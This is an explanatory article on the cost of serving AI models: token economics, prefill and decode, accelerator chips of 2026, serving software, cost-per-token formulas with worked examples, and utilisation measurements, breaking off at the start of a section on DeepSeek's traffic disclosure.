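# What it costs to serve AI models, and what it costs to move them between chip architectures

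## Serving a trained model: tokens, chips and software

Serving an AI model, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer people's queries. Training produces a very large, fixed set of numbers called weights. Serving repeatedly multiplies these weights by numbers that represent the user's text until the answer is complete. Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and most providers charge a price per million tokens.

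Every token takes some chip time, electricity and building space. The industry now calls these costs, and the prices charged for tokens, "tokenomics". In a conference talk, *From Fab To Token*, Nanos (2026) used the word for the whole path from the chip factory to the running model. This use is unrelated to the one in cryptocurrency, where tokenomics means the rules for issuing and distributing a digital coin.

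### How a model answers a query

When a user pastes in a 10,000-token contract and asks for a summary, the model does the work in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass. For each token, the chip computes intermediate results, called keys and values, and keeps them in memory as the KV cache, which the model will need when it writes. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

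Prefill and decode have different hardware limits, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. During prefill, the chip applies the same weights to thousands of tokens at once. It multiplies one large matrix by another and does a great deal of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can work. During decode, each user's request adds only one token per step. The chip must still fetch the model's weights and reread the KV cache to produce that token, but it does very little arithmetic with each number. Its speed is then limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic units. Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

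Many large models reduce the fetching with a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is a typical case. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), it has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion for any one token, because each token uses 8 experts out of 256, plus one that all tokens share. The other weights must still stay in memory because the next token may need them. How much memory the weights fill depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number and in what layout. FP8 uses 8 bits, or one byte, per number, so Ergo's weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes in that format and roughly half that in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4.

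A chip that decodes for one user leaves most of its arithmetic units idle, so operators process many users' requests together as a batch. This lowers the cost of each token because the whole batch shares each reading of the weights. But each conversation has its own KV cache, and Peake points out that with long conversations the traffic to and from these caches becomes the new bottleneck.

Batching also makes each user wait longer, and two measures describe this trade-off. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a system produces for all its users together. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a hypothetical example in a Sequoia podcast interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. A machine serves a batch of 100 users at 10 tokens per second each, for a throughput of 1,000 tokens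 per second. The same machine could serve one user alone at 250 tokens per second, which would also be its throughput. The machine costs the same per hour either way, so each token costs four times as much in the second case, but a 500-token answer arrives in 2 seconds instead of 50.

Real machines can run at many settings between those two. Patel guesses that the average person wants 50 or 100 tokens per second. At 50, a new token appears about every 20 milliseconds. Interactivity excludes the delay before the first token, which users notice separately. A firm that summarises documents overnight will choose a large batch, while a firm that sells a live coding assistant will pay for speed. For this reason InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, and *MLPerf Endpoints*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, both plot throughput against interactivity. SemiAnalysis notes that the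 chip with the highest throughput may reach it only at a speed too slow for a real-time product.

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which is called disaggregated serving. The prefill chips send each finished KV cache over the network to the decode chips. The two groups can use different kinds of chips, and in 2026 several makers began selling such pairs.

### The chips on offer in late 2026

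An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. For serving, much depends on where it keeps the weights and the KV cache. Most designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A few use SRAM, memory on the processor itself, which is much faster but holds much less.

**Nvidia's GPUs** are the most widely used. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, runs thousands of small tasks in parallel and can train models, serve them, draw graphics and run scientific simulations. Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). 虎嗅网's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese survey, put Nvidia's share of the inference-chip market at 74% in July.

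**AMD's GPUs**, sold under the name Instinct, are the closest substitute for Nvidia's because they follow the same general design. AMD sells the newest, the MI455X, in a 72-chip rack called Helios. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) repeats AMD's claim that the rack has 50% more memory than Nvidia's equivalent. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle back the chip.

**Google's TPU** (tensor processing unit) is a more specialised chip, built around large grids of multipliers for matrix arithmetic. In April 2026, Google split the eighth generation into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). In November it added the 8i Max and the 8tx (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8i Max is for very long prompts and conversations, and the 8tx is for confidential work, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.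 Customers used to get TPUs only by renting them from Google, but Meta now has them in its own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes this as the first sale to outsiders.

**Amazon's Trainium** is a chip that customers have so far rented through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that sales to outside data centres will begin in 2027. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, in machines of up to 144 chips (Amazon, *Trainium3 UltraServers now available*, 2025). On December 1, 2026, Amazon added a companion chip that handles decode from SRAM while Trainium3 handles prefill. Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 on the pair, which is still in limited preview (Dotson, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, 2026).

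**The Groq design** uses SRAM and no HBM. Nvidia took it over in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips. Each chip holds about 500 megabytes, against 288 gigabytes for one Rubin GPU, so Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) estimates that a model with 31 billion weights in FP8 needs about 62 chips. By the same arithmetic, Ergo would fill almost nine racks, not counting the KV cache. To make up for the limited memory, Nvidia pairs Groq racks with Rubin GPUs.

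**Cerebras** makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other makers cut into dozens of chips. Data that would otherwise travel between chips stays on one piece of silicon, which makes decode very fast. OpenAI uses Cerebras machines for some of its serving. The machines also depend on SRAM, and Patel doubts that the largest models, those with more than ten trillion weights, will fit on them when conversations are long.

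**Huawei's Ascend** is the leading Chinese accelerator. It matters most inside China, because US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips there. Patel says the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its V4 model to suit both Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's chip.

Besides these seven, Microsoft has its own accelerator, Maia 200, and smaller firms such as d-Matrix and Furiosa sell inference chips.

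### The software between a model and a chip

Developers write a model in a framework, a programming library such as PyTorch or JAX, where one line of code can multiply two matrices without specifying a chip. A compiler then turns the model into a plan for a particular chip that sets which operations to merge, where to store data in memory, and what order to run the operations in. For each operation, the plan calls a kernel, a small program that performs it. Engineers tune kernels closely to the chip because the best way to divide a matrix depends on the size of the chip's arithmetic units and memories.

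The serving engine is the program that takes in users' requests, groups them into batches, divides the memory among their KV caches and sends back the tokens. The two best-known engines, vLLM and SGLang, are open source. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) describes what each contributed. vLLM stores the KV cache in small blocks, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory, which wastes less space and fits more users on a chip. SGLang reuses stored results when several requests begin with the same text, which avoids repeating the prefill. Wu and Deng also describe gains from kernels such as FlashAttention-2, which sped up the step in which a model looks back over earlier tokens, mainly by moving less data to and from memory. They conclude that a token has no fixed cost, since the cost of the same token varies with the kernel, the chip generation,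 the batch and the memory layout.

On Nvidia's chips, the company's CUDA programming platform provides the lower layers of this stack. CUDA includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler, debugging tools, and libraries of finished kernels for matrix multiplication and for communication between chips. The first GPU that could run CUDA came out in 2006, and Peake notes that each generation since has added new hardware without changing how people program the chips. As a result, twenty years of kernels have accumulated. Engineers may have to retune an old kernel to get full speed from a new GPU, but they seldom have to rewrite it from scratch.

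CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips. AMD has a platform called ROCm, Huawei has one called CANN, Amazon has one called Neuron, and Google has a compiler called XLA. All of them connect to PyTorch at the top of the software stack, so a model that uses only standard operations can often move with few changes. AWS, which sells access to Trainium3, says that existing PyTorch and JAX code runs on it with no changes, but this claim concerns only the top layer. If a model relies on a custom CUDA kernel, someone has to write an equivalent for the new chip, and code that runs on a chip may still run slowly.

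How much this constrains a buyer depends partly on the buyer's size. Small teams use PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang without modification, so they depend on whichever chips those projects support best. The biggest AI developers maintain their own versions of such software and can write kernels for any chip that justifies the effort.

### A recurring bill

A developer pays to train a model once, but serving it costs money on every query. Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of the chips, including purchase or rent, power, building, network and upkeep. Most of it is due whether or not the chips are busy, so the cost per token also depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a system's possible output that its owner sells or uses. Buyers compare chips by performance per dollar, the number of tokens produced per dollar of TCO at a stated interactivity.

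By that measure Nvidia now has rivals. Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that Amazon's Trainium3 beats Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, on InferenceX. They also say that the companies Amazon would compete with charge huge markups. The GB300 is a generation behind Rubin, so the result does not show that Trainium3 beats Nvidia's best system. But it suggests that a buyer who can use only one maker's chips may pay more than necessary.

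A buyer who changes supplier also faces a switching cost, which covers everything the buyer loses or pays in the move, including delay and lost performance. Part of it is the engineers' time spent on porting, which means making a model and its serving software run well on another chip architecture. Patel thinks the software part is shrinking because AI models have become good at writing kernels. He thinks co-design, the shaping of a model, its software and its chip to suit one another, ties buyers to a supplier more strongly. A model designed for Nvidia's GPUs may run poorly on a TPU even with good kernels. If he is right, lower software costs alone will not make switching cheap.

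Moving to another chip saves a buyer money if the total saving on future tokens exceeds the cost of the move. Evidence on the cost of serving comes from cost models, which calculate the cost of a token from a chip's properties, and from reports of load and energy use in running systems. It also comes from market prices and company accounts, which show what customers and AI firms pay, and from benchmarks that run the same model on different chips. Evidence on the cost of moving comes from economic theory about when a change pays for itself, engineering analysis of why code and models do not carry over, controlled tests of porting, and case reports from firms that changed chips or run several kinds.

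## Theory: calculating what a token costs

A cost model estimates what a token costs from the properties of a chip and an AI model, before anyone runs the one on the other. Every such estimate comes down to one division:

cost per token = hourly cost of the system ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

For a firm that rents, the hourly cost is the rent. For an owner, it is the total cost of ownership divided by the hours in the machine's life, so it depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. A $500,000 machine costs about $14 an hour over four years and $9.50 over six, before running costs. Engineers' wages should be included too, but firms typically leave them out because they are hard to track, according to a guide to inference economics published by O'Reilly.

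Utilisation, the share of a system's capacity that is actually used, is easy to overlook. In *The tokenomics of self-hosted LLMs* (2026), Trevor Royer of the software firm Red Hat describes a company whose engineers raise a system's capacity from 1,440 million to 1,800 million tokens a day. If the company still uses only 500 million a day, each token costs the same as before. Most public calculators ignore utilisation. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) covers 15 or more of them, and over 90% take only the model's name and the number of tokens as inputs.

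### A worked example

Suppose a firm rents a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from the Hopper generation, for $20 an hour. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives a March 2026 price of $2.49 an hour for one H100, or about $20 for eight. Together the eight chips can read 26.8 terabytes per second from their memory. The firm serves a model with 70 GB of weights, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B in FP8. Each user's KV cache takes up 2.6 GB, which in Llama 3 70B holds a conversation of about 8,000 tokens.

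The simplest estimate counts only memory reads. In each decode step, the chips read the weights once for the whole batch and each user's KV cache once, as Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, explains in the lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). With one user, the chips read 72.6 GB in 2.7 milliseconds to produce one token. The server costs about half a cent per second, so a million tokens cost about $15.

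With 64 users, the chips read the same 70 GB of weights plus 64 caches, 236 GB in all. That takes 8.8 milliseconds and yields 64 tokens, so the cost drops to $0.77 per million tokens, but each user receives 113 tokens per second instead of 369.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 369 | $15.05 |
| 8 | 91 GB | 295 | $2.35 |
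| 64 | 236 GB | 113 | $0.77 |
| 219 | 639 GB | 42 | $0.61 |

The table stops at 219 users because their caches and the weights fill the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. Even with unlimited memory, the cost could not fall much further. Users share the weight reads, but each user's 2.6 GB cache must be read separately for every token, which costs $0.54 per million tokens at any batch size.

All these figures assume a server at full load. If the firm sells only 30% of the tokens the server could produce, the cost at 64 users rises from $0.77 to $2.55, slightly more than the cost with a batch of eight at full load.

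The estimate is a lower bound because real chips never quite reach their rated memory speed, and they also spend time on arithmetic and on exchanging data with one another.

### Arithmetic, memory and the network

Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI built a fuller calculation in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025). It combines four limits on speed: arithmetic, memory reads, network bandwidth and network delay.

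The simplest case has one chip and short conversations, so that the KV cache hardly matters. In each decode step the chip reads every weight once. It also performs two operations per weight for each user, a multiplication and an addition. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the operations per second. Dividing the time by b gives the chip time per token. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of p × C ÷ (2 × B), which Erdil writes as b*. An H100 performs 2 quadrillion FP8 operations and reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so its b* is about 300 users. A smaller batch leaves arithmetic units idle, and a larger one makes everyone wait longer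 without lowering the cost per token. In the worked example, the arithmetic for 64 users would take less than one of the 8.8 milliseconds.

An operator who wants more speed can spread the weights over many chips, which shortens both reading and arithmetic. The obstacle is delay. A model consists of a stack of layers, and several times in each layer the chips must combine their partial results before any of them can go on. Even a tiny message takes about a microsecond to pass from one chip to the next. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each of which passes twice round a ring of √G chips, where G is the total number of chips:

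time per step = 8 × L × t × (√G − 1) + (time on one chip ÷ G)

L is the number of layers and t the delay between neighbouring chips. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading the weights but lengthens the delay, so every model slows down beyond a certain number of chips. For Llama 3 70B in a 16-bit format, that number is 26 H100s, where the delay takes about 2.6 milliseconds per token and the reading 1.6, and one user receives at most 234 tokens per second. Without the delay, eight times as many chips would work four times as fast, so an operator could keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost per token.

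Network bandwidth limits speed and also makes high speed expensive. Erdil calculates that if messages had no size, running at top speed would cost only about three times the minimum. But each user adds data to every exchange, and users cannot share this traffic as they share the weight reads. A hundred users per chip can add about 16 microseconds to each exchange, more than twice the shortest delay that Nvidia's software allows. A provider that sells speed must therefore run batches well below 300 and waste much of the arithmetic capacity it pays for.

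The full calculation takes the larger of the memory and arithmetic times, then adds the network time and the few microseconds it takes to start each kernel. It assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its rated arithmetic speed and 75% of its rated memory speed. Erdil's program tries many combinations of chip count and batch size and keeps the cheapest one for each speed. This produces a curve of cost against speed for each model, which rises steeply as speed approaches the model's maximum.

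To find where on the curve a provider would settle, Erdil assumed that customers weigh speed against price. The following results are for H100s at $2 an hour each, FP8 weights, speculative decoding (explained below), and customers who would pay up to 16 times as much for twice the speed.

| Model | Chips | Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Top speed at any cost |
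|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |

Even for such impatient customers, the best setting is only a little over half the top speed. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, is faster and cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B despite having far more weights. The prices are old because the models date from 2024 and the chip from 2022. Across the three generations of Nvidia chips that Erdil compared, each new one raised speed by about 25% at the same cost per token and halved the number of chips needed.

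The calculation gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Speed rises with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20%, because the network delay remains. This explains why Groq's earlier chips, which had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia provider in 2024.

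In long conversations, the KV cache affects cost more than the weights do. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token of conversation, so a 100,000-token conversation has a 36 GB cache. Reading the whole cache for each new token costs $6.06 per million new tokens on H100s, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed form of about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts this cost to roughly a sixth. However, its chips do about four times as much arithmetic to compute attention over the conversation.

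### How each technique changes the sum

Larger batches cut the weight reads per token. Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller gain, though still more than a hundredfold, in tests of Qwen3-14B, a small model, on one H100 at an assumed $4 an hour. The cost fell from $7.96 per million output tokens at a batch of one to $0.063 with continuous batching, in which new requests replace finished ones after any step. This was an offline test with requests always waiting, so it shows the gain at its largest.

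Larger batches slow the output each user receives. Some coding assistants sell a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, and Pope attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches. A slow mode would save much less, because once enough users share the cost of reading the weights, the remaining cost is each user's own arithmetic and cache reads, which larger batches do not reduce.

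Prompt caching removes prefill work. In prefill, the chips read the weights once for thousands of tokens, so they spend nearly all the time on arithmetic, which batching doesn't reduce. Each prompt token of the 70 GB model takes about 140 billion operations. At their rated speed, the eight H100s need 70 milliseconds for an 8,000-token prompt, which costs about $0.0004, or 5 cents per million tokens. A 500-token answer at $0.77 per million also costs about $0.0004. If the provider has kept the KV cache from an earlier request that began with the same text, it skips the prefill and halves the cost of the whole request. Royer notes that such repeats are common because chat programs resend the entire history with each message. A stored cache takes up memory, and the chips must still reread it for every token of the answer.

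Lower-precision number formats shrink the data. Moving the weights from FP8 to a 4-bit format halves them to 35 GB. For a single user, this nearly halves the cost, from $15.05 to $7.79. At 64 users, the caches account for most of the reads, so the cost drops only from $0.77 to $0.65. Halving the caches too would bring it to $0.38. The gain is larger when smaller weights let a model fit on fewer chips, because fewer chips exchange less data. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens on 13 chips in 16 bits and $0.23 on 4 chips in 4 bits, and that the 4-chip setup is about 47% faster. None of these calculations account for rounding the numbers, which can make answers worse.

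Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic at any batch size, but it reduces memory reads substantially only when the batch is small. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights per token, so it does a twentieth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, which would use all its weights for every token. But different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, a batch of b users needs on average a share 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts. Ergo picks 8 experts out of 256 for each token, so s is 32. In FP8, one user needs 55 GB of weights per step, while 64 users need about 87% of the experts, or about 960 GB, which is 15 GB per user. With a thousand users, the chips read all 1,100 GB in every step, but each user's share falls to 1.1 GB.

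So the saving goes to operators with many users. Pope's rule of thumb is that memory reads and arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. For Ergo that is 6,000 conversations at once, and more when the conversations are long. A large provider can fill such a batch, but a company running the model for its own staff usually cannot.

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the large model's weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It accepts them up to the first mistake, which it corrects. The checking rule keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had written every token itself. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses, each pass yields on average (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens.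 Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% between larger and smaller Llama models. With an 80% acceptance rate and four guesses, the formula gives 2.95 tokens per pass.

In the worked example, one pass over 236 GB would then produce nearly three tokens for each of the 64 users. The small model also has to read memory, which reduces the gain. If its four passes read 65 GB in total, the cost falls from $0.77 to about $0.33. With an ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama as the small model, the chips also have to read 67 GB of caches on each of the four passes, and the cost falls only to about $0.59. A provider therefore needs a small model with a compact cache. For short conversations, Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at 12% more cost per token.

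### Different chips for prefill and decode

By itself, disaggregated serving leaves the total work unchanged. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip time for a request as P + O × D seconds, where P is the prefill time, O is the number of output tokens and D is the decode time per output token. This total is the same however the operator divides the chips. The gain comes from letting the prefill and decode chips each use the batch size and layout that suit them. With a mixture of experts, for instance, small groups of chips often suit prefill, while large groups suit decode because each chip then holds fewer of the experts that a batch needs.

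The division of chips between prefill and decode has to match the workload, because every request passes through both groups and the slower one limits throughput. The best ratio of prefill chips to decode chips is P ÷ (O × D). On a server with eight H100s and a small Llama model, Pandey and colleagues found that one prefill chip was best for prompts of about 1,000 tokens with answers of about 2,000, while six were best for 32,768-token prompts with 256-token answers. They calculate that an operator who keeps one fixed ratio loses 41% to 43% of the possible throughput on the least suitable workload.

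Using different chips for the two groups can bring a larger gain. In the worked example, prefill of an 8,000-token prompt takes 70 milliseconds of arithmetic and under 3 milliseconds of weight reads. A decode step for 64 users takes 8.8 milliseconds of memory reads and less than 1 millisecond of arithmetic. A buyer who pays for a chip with plenty of both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth therefore leaves one of them mostly idle at each stage.

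The memory that sits idle during prefill is expensive. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price per gigabyte of ordinary memory fell by about half from 2022 to 2025, though all memory prices surged in 2026. A prefill chip could do without high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia planned such a chip, the CPX, but according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX everything we know* (2026), it replaced that plan with the Groq rack, which speeds up decode instead.

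A Groq 3 chip has very high memory bandwidth but little memory. Nvidia lists its bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, which Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA's LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* puts at nearly seven times the 22 terabytes per second of a Rubin GPU. A Rubin GPU needs about 13 milliseconds to read its whole memory, while a Groq chip needs about 3 microseconds because it has only 500 megabytes to read. The weights and 64 caches of the worked example would fill 473 Groq chips, nearly two racks. Erdil's formula then predicts that nearly all the time goes to network delay and almost none to reading memory, so Groq's network matters as much as its memory.

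Nvidia works around the shortage of space by keeping the caches off the Groq chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) describes a system in which Rubin GPUs do the prefill and the part of decode that looks back over the conversation, and the Groq chips do the rest. In the worked example, the Groq chips would hold only the 70 GB of weights, which takes 140 chips. Nvidia reports 3,400 tokens per second for one user on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, with 100,000-token conversations.

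According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's own curves show up to five times the interactivity at the fast end of the range, but they also show total throughput per watt falling as more of the work moves to the Groq chips. GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

Cerebras is adopting the same arrangement. In March 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a service that uses its Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines for decode. Cerebras expects the split to provide five times as much high-speed capacity because its wafers no longer process prompts. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, acknowledges that the market is limited in IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*: "If you want slow inference, there will be cheaper ways to go."

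Ma and Patterson, both of Google, are sceptical of chips that rely on SRAM alone. They point out that language models soon outgrew the memory on Groq's and Cerebras's chips, and that both companies later had to add external memory. Specialised pairs also worsen the fixed-ratio problem. An operator with identical chips can move some from decode to prefill when prompts get longer, but a Groq chip is a poor substitute for a GPU. IEEE ComSoc describes the split as ideal for large, stable workloads, but says most customers have mixed workloads and still do better with one kind of system for both stages.

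### How well the predictions match real systems

The simplest calculations are far too optimistic. Pandey and colleagues, two of whom work at Nvidia, timed individual steps of several Llama and Qwen models on H100s and compared them with a basic estimate that uses only the rated arithmetic and memory speeds. The estimate was off by an average of 57% for prefill and 40% for decode. It assumes that every unit on the chip stays busy, but part of the chip often sits idle while processing the last portion of a matrix. It also leaves out the fixed time it takes to start kernels and schedule requests, which dominates when batches are small. If decode in the worked example were also 40% slower than estimated, serving 64 users would cost about $1.28 per million tokens instead of $0.77.

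Pandey and colleagues got more accurate estimates by modelling how kernels cut matrices into tiles and which data the chip already holds in its fast on-chip memory. This reduced the average error to about 9% for both prefill and decode on the H100. On the newer GB300, the error was 20% for prefill and 17% for decode. These errors did little harm when deciding how to divide chips between the two stages, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. On an eight-chip H100 server, the method picked the best division in all six cases they measured.

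Simpler models become more accurate when they include measured corrections, such as Erdil's 70% for arithmetic and 75% for memory. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) uses 85% and 80% for the H100, but 100% of rated arithmetic for the older A100, partly because the H100 slows down when it gets hot. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) tested one corrected model against 13 public measurements that were not used to fit it. Twelve were within a factor of two, over a 65-fold range of throughput. That is accurate enough to plan a budget, but of little help in judging whether one chip is 30% cheaper than another.

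The corrections also depend on the chip, and nobody has them for a new architecture until someone has run models on it. Calculation is therefore least reliable for buyers considering a move, who need it most.

The formulas also assume a steady batch of identical requests, whereas real requests arrive unevenly and vary in length. When the caches outgrow the memory, the serving engine drops a conversation and later repeats its prefill. *ServeCast* (Incerto, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the queue of requests on top of a timing formula much like Erdil's, with three constants fitted to short tests on the chip. Its predictions for vLLM running on three GPUs were off by an average of 6.4% for throughput and 11.9% for the delay before the first token. The constants from one AI model also worked reasonably well for others on the same GPU, but they do not carry over to a different GPU.

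Erdil checked his results against the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the square-root rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-weight model and 56 for one with 405 billion, about what the leading providers on Nvidia chips achieved. It also matches measurements from 2022 on Google's TPUs, where the fastest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

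Other comparisons are weaker. One provider served Llama 3 70B faster and more cheaply than the full calculation allowed, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must have used speculative decoding or something similar, which brings the prediction in line, but he acknowledges that better software for exchanging data between chips could also explain the gap. He chose the value that customers place on speed to fit the same market data, so his claim that the model matches many facts without any fitting is too strong for the part that predicts where providers settle. Matching prices is also a loose test, because a price includes a profit or a subsidy that outsiders cannot see.

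Every calculation of this kind assumes a utilisation rate rather than predicting it. Lowering that rate from 80% to 30% multiplies the calculated cost of a token by 2.7, a bigger change than the typical error of the crudest estimate of decode.

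## Reports from running systems: load, utilisation and energy

Utilisation depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes to answer, so operators cannot simply choose it. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, the independent researcher Chitral Patil sent requests to a server at controlled rates and calculated the cost per token.

### How cost changes with the request rate

Patil rented a machine with two Nvidia H100s from Microsoft's Azure cloud for $13.96 an hour and ran three open models on vLLM. Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model and ran on one chip. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, also ran on one. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion, needed both. Patil tested each model in a 16-bit format and in FP8, at seven average rates from 1 to 200 requests per second, which makes 42 runs. Every prompt had 512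 random tokens and every answer 256, and the requests arrived at random intervals. These are the results for Llama in 16 bits on one H100:

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 44 ms | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 49 ms | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 114 ms | $0.37 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 418 ms | $0.32 | 1.02 |
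| 100 | 2,561 ms | $0.31 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 3,748 ms | $0.31 | 1.00 |

At one request per second, the chip generates about 255 tokens per second because users request no more. At full load it generates 6,238, so a calculator that assumes full load underestimates the cost at one request per second by a factor of 24. Across the six combinations of model and format, that factor ranged from 17.5 to 36.3. Ten requests per second, or 864,000 a day, use only about 40% of the capacity of one H100 running Llama, and the calculator still underestimates the cost by a factor of 2.5.

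The size of the error follows from the cost formula, but the measurements also show how utilisation relates to the request rate, which a firm can estimate from its own traffic. The largest errors also occur in a situation that most firms would avoid. Patil acknowledges that a cost-conscious operator with one request per second would share the chip with other work or buy tokens from a provider.

At full load, 200 requests per second, the slowest 1% of users waited at least 7.4 seconds for a first token. Patil calculated the cost of promising 99% of users a first token within 0.3 seconds and at least 20 tokens per second after that. Under those targets, Llama in 16 bits could handle no more than 25 requests per second, at a cost 18% above the minimum. For the other models and formats, meeting the targets added between 13% and 91% to the cost.

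The dollar amounts are high because Patil paid $6.98 an hour per H100, the top of the $1.49 to $6.98 range that *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) gives for that year. At $2.49 an hour, Llama would cost $2.71 per million tokens on the quiet server and $0.11 at full load. The single-chip figures assume that another customer pays for the second H100 in the machine; if nobody does, they double. Neither correction changes the ratios in the table.

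Patil also found that mixing prompt and answer lengths widened the gap between quiet and full servers to as much as 48 times. When many prompts began with the same text, prompt caching cut the cost by 20% to 22% at 100 requests per second but made no difference at 10 or fewer. At 25 requests per second, prompts of 4,096 tokens with answers of 1,024 cost about two and a half times as much per output token, so the prices in the table apply only to short exchanges. All the traffic was synthetic, including an hour-long "live" test with simulated users.

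A second round of tests used the A100, the generation before the H100, at $3.67 an hour. At one request per second, Llama in 16 bits cost about $4.00 per million tokens on the A100 and $7.60 on the H100. At full load the H100 was cheaper, at $0.31 against $0.35 on the A100. The A100 was cheaper up to roughly 25 requests per second, because the H100's extra speed goes unused at low load.

The FP8 number format cut Llama's full-load cost by 23% on the H100 but raised it by 17% on the A100, which has no FP8 circuits and emulates the format in software. The choice of serving engine mattered even more. On the H100, Llama cost $0.63 per million tokens with SGLang and $0.31 with vLLM, a bigger difference than between the two chips at full load. Both chips run CUDA, so Patil's comparison leaves out the work of moving to another maker's architecture.

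### One day at DeepSeek

Synthetic tests cannot show how busy a commercial service is. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, which the Chinese developer posted on March 1, 2025, covers 24 hours of real traffic to its V3 and R1 models, starting at noon on February 27. It was the company's first disclosure about its inference margins, according to techpartner.news' *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*.

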